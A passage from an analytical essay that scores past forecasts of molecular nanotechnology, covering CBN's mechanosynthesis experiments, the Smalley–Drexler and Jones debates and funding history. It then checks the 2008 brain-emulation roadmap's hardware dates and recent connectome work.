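Yudkowsky's early prediction that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" was wrong. His 1999 claim that its first uses would be "entirely destructive" is untested, since there have been no first uses. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls having acknowledged that "nanotech could wipe out humanity" while still believing that, if humanity survived, the Singularity was bound to happen and turn out well. That warning had no date or probability, so it can't be scored. The absence of a catastrophe shows only that he was wrong about how soon anyone would face the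 danger.

Kurzweil's forecasts don't fall due until the end of 2029. In the questions and answers for his 2005 book, he said the nanotechnology revolution would "achieve maturity in the 2020s". He said its "killer app" would be nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the bloodstream destroying pathogens, clearing debris, correcting errors in DNA and reversing ageing.

Kurzweil has since moved the date. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he expects in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, that people will master atom-by-atom placement around the 2030s, with medical nanobots to follow within a decade. A Business Standard review of the book also gives the 2030s as the date for nanobots in people's capillaries. Counting from 2005, the wait has grown from 20 years (the mid-2020s) to 30 (the mid-2030s). If the new date holds, the delay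 ratio will be about 1.5, the same as the first allowance Armstrong suggested for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup working on a brain-computer interface. Inhaled nanoparticles would enter the brain through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company has raised $27 million and is doing preclinical work, including some experiments on mice, and that the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Even if the interface succeeds, it would match the forecast only superficially at best, because it would use charged particles controlled by a cap rather than robots that repair DNA.

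Drexler's record is better than his followers', leaving aside the second-hand figure of 2013. Ventura quotes *Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler published in 1991 with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. On when molecular nanotechnology would arrive, they wrote, "No one knows." Ventura concludes that asking how much of Drexler's path has come into view is more revealing than asking whether he missed a deadline. That is a fair defence of Drexler, but it doesn't apply to forecasters who did set deadlines.

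### The scenarios and the 2007 roadmap

In 2007 CRN brought together more than 50 people from six continents, who wrote eight scenarios about a world with nanofactories. Their only instruction was to assume that nanofactory technology would arrive no later than 2022. That year has passed, but it was only a premise for the scenarios, so it isn't included in the tally. The introduction to the scenarios comes close to a forecast. It calls a 15-year timeframe "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous", and says the technology should arrive "relatively soon". This is too vague to score separately from the timeline CRN had already published.

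One of the eight scenarios, "A Goal Postponed" from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, resembles what happened. Sensors, electronics and other practical fields advance quickly, while the original aim of building fabrication systems at the nanoscale is set aside. But in the scenario, structures of billions of precisely placed atoms also become almost commonplace by 2018. Eight years after that date, CBN's largest carbon pattern had 18 atoms. With eight different scenarios, one was fairly likely to resemble the outcome, which is another reason not to score them.

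The *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* also appeared in 2007. Somewhereville's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) recounts that Phoenix live-blogged its launch conference. CRN described the roadmap as a multi-year effort to work out how existing laboratory techniques for atomically precise fabrication could lead step by step to more advanced products. By that description it is a plan in Armstrong's sense, and it remains untested because nobody has yet carried it through to a productive nanosystem. CRN was wrong to treat its publication as a sign that the technology was near, because a group can write a plan long before anyone can carry it out.

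### The Freitas and Merkle plan

Freitas gave the most useful forecast of the period in a 2007 interview with the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. The interviewer asked how long his team would need to build a molecular assembler on $1 million a year. He instead gave a budget for a larger programme, making the "perhaps unrealistic" assumption that all the money would go towards a primitive nanofactory.

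| Years | Spending per year | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | $1–5 million | Carbon placed at chosen positions on a diamond surface |
| 6–11 | $20–50 million | None stated in the interview |
| 12–16 | About $100 million | A simple working desktop nanofactory |

He put the total at about $900 million. The phases as stated add up to between $625 million and $825 million, so his total is about $75 million above the top of that range. He also warned that if the effort lacked focus, the project could easily take twice as long (32 years) and cost ten times more ($9 billion), "or worse".

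The first phase has the clearest target. Freitas thought a team could learn to make very simple diamond structures from carbon and hydrogen, using a scanning probe in a vacuum, for about $5 million over five years, although "probably not terribly reliably, at first". He expected success to attract the much larger sums that the later phases required. A fuller version of the plan was not published until 2025, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006), a web page updated since, lists it as a report dated "2008/2025".

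The forecast was conditional on adequate funding, which the programme lacked for at least the first few years. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its participants' donated time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. Most of the increase came from a British research council's support for experiments by the physicist Philip Moriarty. Because $0.8 million is close to the $1 million minimum, it is reasonable to argue that the first phase should have produced visible progress towards the first milestone. But the nanofactory itself depended on a further 11 years of much heavier spending, so that forecast is untested. The Collaboration's forecast of medical nanorobots "perhaps by the 2020s" is also untested, because it assumed ideal funding.

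CBN has probably had more money. Its May 2026 paper names the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund and the Canadian Bank Note Company as funders but gives no amounts. The paper has 47 authors. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, their cost alone would be $4.7 million a year, near the top of the range for the first phase.

The delay ratio for the first milestone depends on what counts as reaching it. The milestone specified diamond, and CBN placed its carbon on silicon, so taken literally, the result doesn't meet it. If silicon is close enough, the milestone took 19 years from the interview instead of five, a ratio of 3.8. That ratio measures the error of someone who expected the result in 2012. It isn't a fair measure of the plan, whose schedule began when the money arrived. Counted from then, the ratio would be lower.

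Freitas was also more cautious than Phoenix about what would follow the first assembler. Phoenix thought that a working nanofactory and its products might come "well under a year" later. Asked about a similar claim by Phoenix, that the step might take months or weeks, Freitas said he was "very skeptical". He expected early nanofactories to be unreliable, expensive and limited in what they could make, with costs falling over "one or two decades" to a minimum of roughly $1 per kilogram. Even if his 16-year programme had started on time in 2007, cheap goods from nanofactories would, by his estimate, have arrived between the early 2030s and the early 2040s.

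### What CBN Nano Technologies has built

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip across a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The current changes with distance, so the instrument can map individual atoms. Researchers have also used such tips to move atoms for more than three decades. But the tip is a poor chemical tool, because the exact arrangement of atoms at its end may be unknown and can change during an experiment, as Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* explains. (Biostasis is a cryonics publication, and cryonicists have a particular hope for this technology: that it will one day repair frozen bodies.)

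CBN reversed the microscope's usual arrangement. The moving part is a silicon chip whose flat crystalline end is the workpiece. Tall molecules standing on the opposite surface replace the tip. Each molecule is both the imaging probe and the tool that does the chemistry, so the experimenters know the structure of their tool to the atom.

The tool molecule has a small cage of carbon atoms, adamantane, with a germanium atom built into it. Adamantane is the smallest possible piece of diamond. Three legs anchor the cage to the surface. On top, attached to the germanium, are two carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a protective cap. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they use it, at a temperature of 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C:

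1. They start with a silicon surface that has a layer of hydrogen atoms on it, which keeps it from reacting.
2. With pulses of voltage they knock off two hydrogen atoms on either side of a trough in the surface. This leaves two silicon atoms with unused bonds.
3. Away from the build site, they raise the voltage to strip the iodine cap from the tool, which exposes the reactive pair of carbon atoms.
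4. They line the tool up with the gap between the two silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
5. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper each time and taking an image after every attempt.
6. When the image changes, the tool has lost its carbon. They move the chip over a fresh molecule and use that to inspect the result.

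In the simulations, one carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom as the surfaces approach. As they separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the pair of carbon atoms stays behind and tips over to bond with the second silicon atom. Mechanical movement supplies all the work needed to overcome the energy barriers. This is mechanosynthesis in the sense that Freitas and Merkle intended, although step 2 still uses electricity. In an earlier paper, CBN had also removed hydrogen mechanically, succeeding in 27 of 28 trials, according to Biostasis.

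When the tool pulls away, the carbon could stay with either the germanium or the silicon. The team calculated that the strengths of those two bonds were within about 1 percent of each other, but in the experiment the germanium bond nearly always broke. The reaction worked better than the calculations suggested, which is encouraging for CBN but also a warning about designing long reaction sequences on a computer.

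The team repeated the procedure to place nine two-carbon units in an X, a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. The units stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The team also pressed a second unit onto one already in place, which made a new carbon–carbon bond and a four-atom chain not previously reported on silicon. This second result matters more than the X because a factory has to build on what it has already made.

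The microscope doesn't identify atoms directly, so Cowie and colleagues inferred the products by comparing images with simulations and ruling out alternatives. The match is close for the two-carbon unit, but the real image of the four-carbon chain lacks one feature that appears in the simulated image. They attribute this to limited resolution, which is plausible. The chain was also by far the most stable of the structures they considered.

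They then built two four-carbon chains side by side, in four steps, and counted how often each step worked:

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one unit to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other unit | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

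These yields are high for work on single atoms, and far above what Freitas had promised for the first attempts. Multiplied together, they give about a 70 percent chance that all four steps succeed in a row. The fall in yield from 93 percent at the first step to 84 percent at the last may be due to chance, since the last step had only 32 trials and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the first. If the fall is real, a plausible cause is that on a crowded site the tool may bond to the neighbouring chain instead of its target, or the new chain may bond to its neighbour. Yields could then drop further as structures become denser, and a nanofactory is meant to build dense structures.

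A third CBN paper, also summarised by Biostasis, describes a tool that removes silicon atoms. The original tool sometimes deposited its carbon on bare silicon and sometimes pulled a silicon atom out. The team changed the molecule's central atom and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin. The higher temperature is still −196 °C, but liquid nitrogen is enough to reach it. The theory of mechanosynthesis predicted that chemists should be able to change the result by redesigning the tool.

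### The distance still to go

All of this happens one operation at a time. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. A single tool placing a million atoms per second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble it, and a million such tools would take about 1,600 years. Finishing the gram in a day would require about 580 billion tools.

CBN's procedure is far slower than a million atoms a second. Each pair of atoms takes several rounds of pressing and imaging, and then a move to a new molecule, because each tool holds only one load of carbon. A factory would need a way to reload its tools.

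The proponents expected self-copying machines to supply enough tools. The Nanofactory Collaboration's designs for medical nanorobots contain many billions of atoms. At a million atoms a second, a tool could place 10 billion atoms in less than three hours. If a machine of about 10 billion atoms could copy itself completely at that speed, and every copy did the same, 40 doublings would produce more than 580 billion machines, in theory in less than a week. At one atom a second, the first copy alone would take more than 300 years. The forecast of a sudden takeoff therefore depends on both a machine that can copy itself and an enormous gain in speed, and CBN has demonstrated neither.

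Errors are the other difficulty. If each step works 93 percent of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.93^100, or about 0.07 percent. That is one perfect part in roughly 1,400 attempts, and a part built in 100 steps would still be tiny. For even odds of completing 100 steps, each step would have to work 99.3 percent of the time. For even odds of completing a million, each step could fail only about once in 1.4 million tries. CBN's record of 100 successes in 100 trials is excellent, but 100 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 3 percent.

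Error correction changes this calculation a great deal. If the team could detect and undo every failure, 100 successful steps at 93 percent would take only about 108 attempts. If it could repair nine failures out of ten, about half of all 100-step parts would be correct. CBN has begun to correct errors. In the silicon experiments, the team noticed an unwanted atom on the surface and removed it in a further step. But error correction requires inspecting the site after each operation, which at present means taking another image. A nanofactory that relied more on inspection would have slower tools and would therefore need more of them.

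## Why is there still no nanofactory?

The three main explanations are that the design is physically or chemically unworkable, that hardly anyone has tried to build it, and that other ways of making very small things drew away the scientists and customers. The evidence best supports a mixture of the first two. Few people tried, largely because most scientists thought the design wouldn't work. CBN's experiments have since weakened the most famous objection, but nobody has yet tested the objections about moving parts at room temperature.

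### Smalley and Drexler

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He campaigned for a national nanotechnology research programme and credited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with starting his own interest in the field. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article for Scientific American, he considered how soon Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would arrive and concluded that "the simple answer is never".

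He gave two reasons. The first, "fat fingers", was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and controlling each one would take more manipulators than could fit around the site, since manipulators are made of atoms too. The second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom bonded to a manipulator firmly enough to be carried might not detach at its destination.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that nobody had proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen places. The atoms in each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machines would not need to hold each atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that make proteins) already do precise chemistry without fingers.

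Chemical & Engineering News printed that letter and three more in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, and can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials that modern technology needs. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, instead of a solvent and random motion, would bring molecules together and keep apart those that might react in unwanted ways. He expected each device to perform millions of operations a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose another target.

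Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that a robot arm that pushed two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short".

That was his most testable claim, and CBN's experiments count heavily against the first half of it. Cowie and colleagues got the product they wanted in 327 of 351 attempts, or 93 percent, in a vacuum and without an enzyme. The tool also released its carbon, so it wasn't too sticky. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) uses calculations to explain why simple mechanical motion can be enough in CBN's hydrogen experiments. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen atom on the silicon. The barrier shrinks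 as the surfaces approach, and once it vanishes, the atom moves to the tool even near absolute zero.

Smalley was partly right, though. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool deposited its carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts, which is much closer to what Smalley expected. CBN got reliable results by preparing the surface or redesigning the tool, as Drexler had said chemists could. Only about four reactions are reliable so far. All the authors work or have worked for CBN, which has filed patents and keeps its underlying data private, so replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

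### Jones's objections

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a stronger case because he concentrated on the whole machine. He agreed that living cells prove nanoscale machines can exist, but he had doubts about rigid machines designed like ordinary factory equipment. He explained these doubts in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on his blog Soft Machines in the mid-2000s.

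His first concern was that the parts might not keep their shape. Designers had drawn nanoscale gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. But atoms at a clean surface often shift and bond to one another, a process physicists call reconstruction, and tiny parts are mostly surface. Some small diamond clusters, for example, have a coating of graphite-like carbon.

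Blue and colleagues saw silicon reconstruct even at 4 kelvin. When they removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, remaining atoms paired up across the gap. In another structure, the atoms seemed to rearrange while the microscope was scanning them, perhaps because of its electric field and current. CBN's carbon structures on hydrogen-coated silicon were stable, so a coating helps. But nobody has yet built a curved or strained machine part to test whether it would also be stable.

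Jones also worried about thermal motion. At room temperature, nanoscale parts constantly flex and change size. Drexler had calculated that a positioning arm could keep its tip steady to within the diameter of an atom. Jones replied that such steadiness was necessary but might not be enough, because the arm's supports would wobble too.

CBN largely avoided this problem by working in extreme cold. For an arm of a given stiffness, the typical thermal displacement grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, so at room temperature it would be up to nine times as large as at 4 kelvin. The effect on unwanted rearrangements is far greater. A standard approximation for how often atoms cross an energy barrier is:

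rate ≈ 10^13 per second × e^(−E/kT)

E is the height of the barrier, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, a rearrangement would take more than a trillion years on average at 77 kelvin, the warmest temperature in CBN's experiments, but only about 25 millionths of a second at room temperature. A barrier of 1.5 electronvolts would last about 50,000 years at room temperature, but in a machine with a billion such weak points, a rearrangement would still occur about every 26 minutes.

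CBN's structures might well survive warming, since breaking a carbon–silicon bond outright takes about 5 electronvolts. But atoms can often rearrange with much less energy, and the cold experiments don't show how much these structures would need to do so. The nanofactory could be kept cold, but that would make it less convenient, and its own machinery would still generate heat.

The heat would come from friction, Jones's third concern. Surface forces become relatively stronger as machines shrink, and many microscopic machines already fail because their parts rub or stick together permanently. Supporters of the nanofactory expect clean, perfect diamond surfaces to slide easily. Jones agreed that friction between them would be low by everyday standards, but he cited simulations that found much more of it than Drexler estimated in *Nanosystems*. A nanofactory would have an enormous internal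 surface and run at high power, so even low friction might heat the parts enough to rearrange their atoms.

CBN's experiments involve no sliding parts, so they provide no evidence about friction. They also don't help with two other gaps Jones identified. Drexler's electric motor existed only in outline, and nobody had designed a seal that would let raw materials in while keeping out almost all water and oxygen.

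Jones correctly called a 15-year timeline "simply not credible", but he never claimed to have proved the machine impossible. In the comments under his post, he said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies.

### Where the money went

The US government established the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal agencies' research spending. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's molecular manufacturing, while the industry's lobbyists had in mind more modest products such as stain-free trousers. Most of the agencies' money went to other kinds of nanotechnology. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they knew of no funding agency that had supported research on Drexler's self-copying assemblers. They attributed this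 to "serious fundamental scientific difficulties", according to a passage quoted by GiveWell.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 the National Research Council published something close to one, *A Matter of Size*. Congress had ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules come together on their own, but the council's committee decided to also consider factories that put molecules in place.

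The committee didn't identify a specific mistake in Drexler's calculations, but it concluded that the speed, error rate, efficiency and range of reactions of nanofactories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. The comparison was generous because Tsiolkovsky was right, though the first satellite came 54 years later. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. A writer for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, called the verdict "quite good compared to previous reports".

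Little came of the recommendation. When GiveWell reviewed the field in 2015, there was still no focused programme to develop the technology. The federal budget that year provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative. By comparison, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit dedicated to the technology, had total revenue of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, another dedicated non-profit, took in $2,194.

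Jones denied that there was a political conspiracy and wrote that few scientists had applied for grants because few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". Drexler also told GiveWell that disagreement about feasibility was holding the field back. Because most scientists had already judged the idea unworkable, there were few experiments, which made it hard for the 2006 committee to judge feasibility. The lack of effort is therefore only weak evidence that the sceptics were right.

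The main exception was CBN. Brian Wang, an early investor, reports in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that it grew out of a secretive startup called Nanofactory, which hired its second employee in 2009. Wang labels this history an AI summary of public information, so the early details are less certain than the later history. CBN was incorporated in 2017 as a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes banknotes and passports and wanted security features that nobody could forge.

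In July 2019 the Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a project costing C$220 million, or about US$170 million (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). The announcement described the project as the first to undertake atomically precise manufacturing "on a commercial scale". In *innovation in nano technologies*, Arya (2019), a member of parliament, called it "the world's first nano-factory". The Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reported a more modest aim, to find out whether manufacturing with atomic accuracy can be done at all.

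CBN's budget weakens the claim that nobody has tried. Jones had told GiveWell that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, and CBN's project was planned on a similar scale. Freitas had allowed five years and at most $25 million for learning to place carbon at chosen positions. CBN published that result nine years after its incorporation and seven years after the government's promise, which alone was worth about US$30 million. The delay ratio is 1.8 counted from the incorporation, or 1.4 from the promise. CBN may have succeeded earlier without publishing, but the published record suggests that even the first step was harder than Freitas expected. But the whole project was to cost less than a fifth of the $900 million that he thought a nanofactory would need, so the full programme remains untried.

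### Other ways to build small things

Scientists who wanted to build precise structures had easier options, such as DNA origami. In this method, they mix one long strand of DNA with many short ones, which pull it into a designed shape as the mixture cools. Vast numbers of copies form at once. A typical shape is about 100 nanometres across, and researchers can join many of them into structures about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned news digest, lists new design rules for faster and more reliable folding, along with a computational framework for designing the micrometre-scale structures.

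Protein design has gone further commercially. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and researchers can now specify a new protein and have living cells make it. Brevix also reports the launch of Skape Bio, which will develop small designed proteins that target a large family of cell receptors, as many existing drugs do. Proteins are atomically precise, but like DNA structures they are generally soft and form in water.

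Chipmakers work with hard materials in enormous quantities. In 2006 the National Research Council committee noted that the latest factories could make wires 90 nanometres wide, and calculated that industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years if the smallest dimension kept halving about every five years. On that schedule, the narrowest wires would now be under 6 nanometres wide. The newest chips, which went into mass production in late 2025, are marketed as "2-nanometre", but their narrowest wires are nearer 10 nanometres wide, or about 40 atoms across.

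None of these methods can make an arbitrary solid object from exactly placed atoms, let alone another factory. But they gave researchers results to publish and products to sell while those working on mechanosynthesis were still struggling to make a single bond. They plausibly drew talent away, although no one has counted the people who would otherwise have worked on nanofactories. They probably mattered less than doubts about feasibility. If investors had believed that a machine able to make almost anything was ten years away, the success of DNA origami would hardly have made them ignore it.

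Drexler doesn't see DNA and protein engineering as rivals to molecular manufacturing. In his letters to Smalley, he counted protein engineering as progress towards it. He later described to GiveWell a device like a 3D printer that would work in water and build with biological molecules. Engineers would use such machines to make stiffer ones, and gradually do without the water. Jones agreed that soft, biological methods were the more promising way to make nanoscale machines. But nobody has yet got from them to a dry diamond factory, and he couldn't see how anyone would, because the two work on incompatible principles.

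### Telling "impossible" from "untried"

Another ten years without a nanofactory would be consistent with both explanations, but testing a much smaller machine could settle the question. If a team used mechanosynthesis to build a bearing from a few hundred atoms, and it kept its shape and turned freely without generating much heat once warmed to room temperature, Jones's objections about reconstruction, thermal motion and friction would mostly be answered. A single failure would rule out only one design. But if well-funded teams built such parts accurately, in several materials and designs, and the parts kept collapsing or seizing up, lack of effort would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

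CBN is some way from running this test, because a diamond-like bearing would need a three-dimensional structure with hydrogen capping its surface. Biostasis reports that, judging by conference abstracts, CBN is now working on carbon groups that contain hydrogen. Simulations could come first, and Jones recommended modelling whole mechanisms at realistic temperatures, with the supports free to wobble along with the parts.

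Even with a perfect bearing, a nanofactory might never be fast enough to be useful. If engineers automated CBN's process but still managed only a few operations a minute, molecular nanotechnology would be possible but useless for making everyday goods. It might still be useful to a banknote company, since a security mark needs very few atoms.

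## Did brain emulation keep to its 2008 roadmap?

Nobody has yet emulated any brain, not even the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. But the Oxford roadmap of 2008 set hardly any deadlines, so the field isn't behind schedule. The roadmap's tables of dates concern only computers, which have improved at roughly the slower of the two rates it considered. Biologists have since mapped the complete nervous systems of a few small animals, but they still can't reliably work out how a brain behaves from its map.

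### What the roadmap proposed

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Software would translate the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding its synapses and estimating how it responds to signals. A computer would then run the model, connected to a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

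How much detail the model needs is still unknown. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from broad mental functions down to quantum mechanics. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants favoured something between levels 4 and 6:

- Level 4, a spiking neural network, treats each neuron as a single unit that fires when its input reaches a threshold.
- Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and follows the voltages and currents in every one.
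- Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment.

Emulating a brain at level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as at level 4. But the coarser models require more understanding, because a modeller who leaves out the chemistry has to know what effect it would have had.

The claim that researchers need little understanding of the whole brain depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict the light from a laser without following every atom in it, because the small-scale events average out. They can't ignore small-scale events in a turbulent fluid, where small eddies affect large ones. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has some level of detail below which events average out as they do in a laser. A model at that level would behave correctly even if nobody knew why.

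Even in the favourable case, researchers have to work out from a scan of dead tissue how each kind of part responds to its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this in 2008 as one of their main uncertainties. They proposed scanning a piece of nervous system whose workings biologists already knew, to test whether researchers could work out the same facts from the images alone.

### Checking the hardware dates

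The roadmap's tables give the earliest year in which a given budget would buy enough computing power, "assuming that Moore's law continues unchanged". An entry of 2019 means that someone with that budget could have bought a suitable computer that year, whether or not anyone had a brain scan or a model to run on it.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a level 4 model of a human brain would need 10^18 operations a second. They estimated that $1 million would buy that much computing in 2042 if prices followed the trend for commodity computers, which improved tenfold every 6.4 years, or in 2019 if they followed the trend for supercomputers, which improved tenfold every 3.7 years. For a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion, the dates were 19.1 years earlier on the commodity trend and 11.1 years earlier on the supercomputer trend.

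The 2019 date contains a mistake. An appendix to the roadmap gives this formula for supercomputers, where t is the year:

operations per second per dollar = 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

In 2008, $1 million would therefore have bought about 10^13 operations a second. Reaching 10^18 takes five tenfold improvements, or about 18.5 years, so the date should be 2026. The printed date of 2019 fits a budget of $100 million, roughly the price of Roadrunner, the Los Alamos supercomputer that Sandberg and Bostrom used to calibrate the formula and cited for the column's first entry, in 2008. Every date in the column is about seven years too early for its stated budget. The dates in the commodity column match its own formula.

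| Level of detail | Operations per second | Commodity estimate, $1 million | Supercomputer estimate as printed | Supercomputer formula, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6: metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The error is obvious when the date is adjusted for a budget of $1 billion. Subtracting 11.1 years from 2019 gives 2008, but in that year $1 billion would have bought only about 10^16 operations a second, a hundredth of the requirement. The corrected date for that budget is 2015.

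The computing requirement also seems to contain a smaller error. The table lists 10^18 operations a second, but its assumptions of 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second multiply to 10^19. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), also puts a human-scale simulation at about 10^19 operations a second. A tenfold increase would delay the dates by another four to six years.

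In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first computer on the public ranking of supercomputers to pass 10^18 operations a second. It cost about $600 million. For that price, the roadmap's supercomputer formula gives a date of 2016 and its commodity formula gives 2025, so Frontier arrived between the two. It came 14 years after the roadmap, instead of the eight given by the supercomputer formula, a delay ratio of 1.7.

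Between Roadrunner and Frontier, computing per dollar improved about 180-fold in 14 years, or tenfold every 6.2 years, which is almost exactly the commodity rate. By 2008 the supercomputer trend had been unusually regular for fifteen years, but the roadmap correctly warned that heat, energy and space might soon slow it.

Cheaper hardware also falls between the estimates. In January 2025 Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card at $1,999, with a peak speed of about 10^14 operations a second. At that price, $1 million would have bought 500 cards, with a combined peak of about 5 × 10^16 operations a second. That is roughly thirty times the commodity formula's estimate for that date and an eighth of the supercomputer formula's. The comparison slightly overstates the cards' performance, since they reach this speed only with less precise arithmetic than Roadrunner used.

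But those 500 cards would have only 16 terabytes of memory in total, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought a level 4 model would need 8,000. They expected that much memory to cost $1 million by 2019, but at that year's price of $3 or $4 a gigabyte, it would have cost at least $24 million. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory, and the speed of the links between chips, a tighter limit on simulating mammal brains than processing speed. The roadmap had expected computing power to be one of the two main constraints, although an appendix noted that computers' storage was growing faster than their ability to read it.

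Frontier has more than 9,000 terabytes of memory. On the roadmap's figures, then, a machine able to run a spiking model of the human brain has existed since 2022, though it would run at a tenth of normal speed if the model really requires 10^19 operations per second. To test feasibility, researchers have used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations approaching the human brain in size. These models are simplified and don't reproduce the wiring of any actual person's brain, because no one has a complete map of that wiring.

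### Scanning

The roadmap gives no dates for its milestones outside computing, so they can be used to measure the field's progress but not to judge whether it is behind schedule.

| Milestone in the roadmap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simulate a whole animal, using general data for its species | Partly reached: worm models reproduce some basic behaviour |
| Make a complete inventory of a nervous system, including how its cells respond | Wiring only, for the worm and fruit fly |
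| Go from tissue to working model without much human help | Not reached |
| Deduce function from a scan | Not reached |
| Emulate a very simple animal, such as *C. elegans* | Not reached |
| Emulate an insect or snail that can learn | Not reached |
| Emulate a mouse or rat | Not reached |

Biologists published the worm's connectome, the map of its neurons and the connections between them, in 1986. The roadmap rightly suggested fruit flies as a promising next step. In September 2026 a group led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, with help from Google, published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain of Google call it the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2026), Berg, Beckett and colleagues count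 166,691 neurons, which have about 125 million connections between them. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace a circuit from the eyes to the legs.

The team cut the fly's nervous system, which is about the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces. They scanned the surface of each piece with an electron microscope, shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth as thick as a human hair, and scanned again. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that seven microscopes ran for a year. AI software then assembled the images into a three-dimensional map, and experts checked it. Januszewski and Jain write that checking the map of a single fly still takes years of human work.

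A mouse brain has about ten thousand times the volume of a fly's, and a human brain about thirty million times. At the fly project's pace, scanning a mouse brain would take tens of thousands of microscope-years, and a human brain more than a hundred million. Nobody would do it that way, since newer microscopes scan with many beams at once and several faster methods are in development. The roadmap was right that emulation needs "relatively modest increases in microscopy resolution", but that statement gives little idea of the scale of the job.

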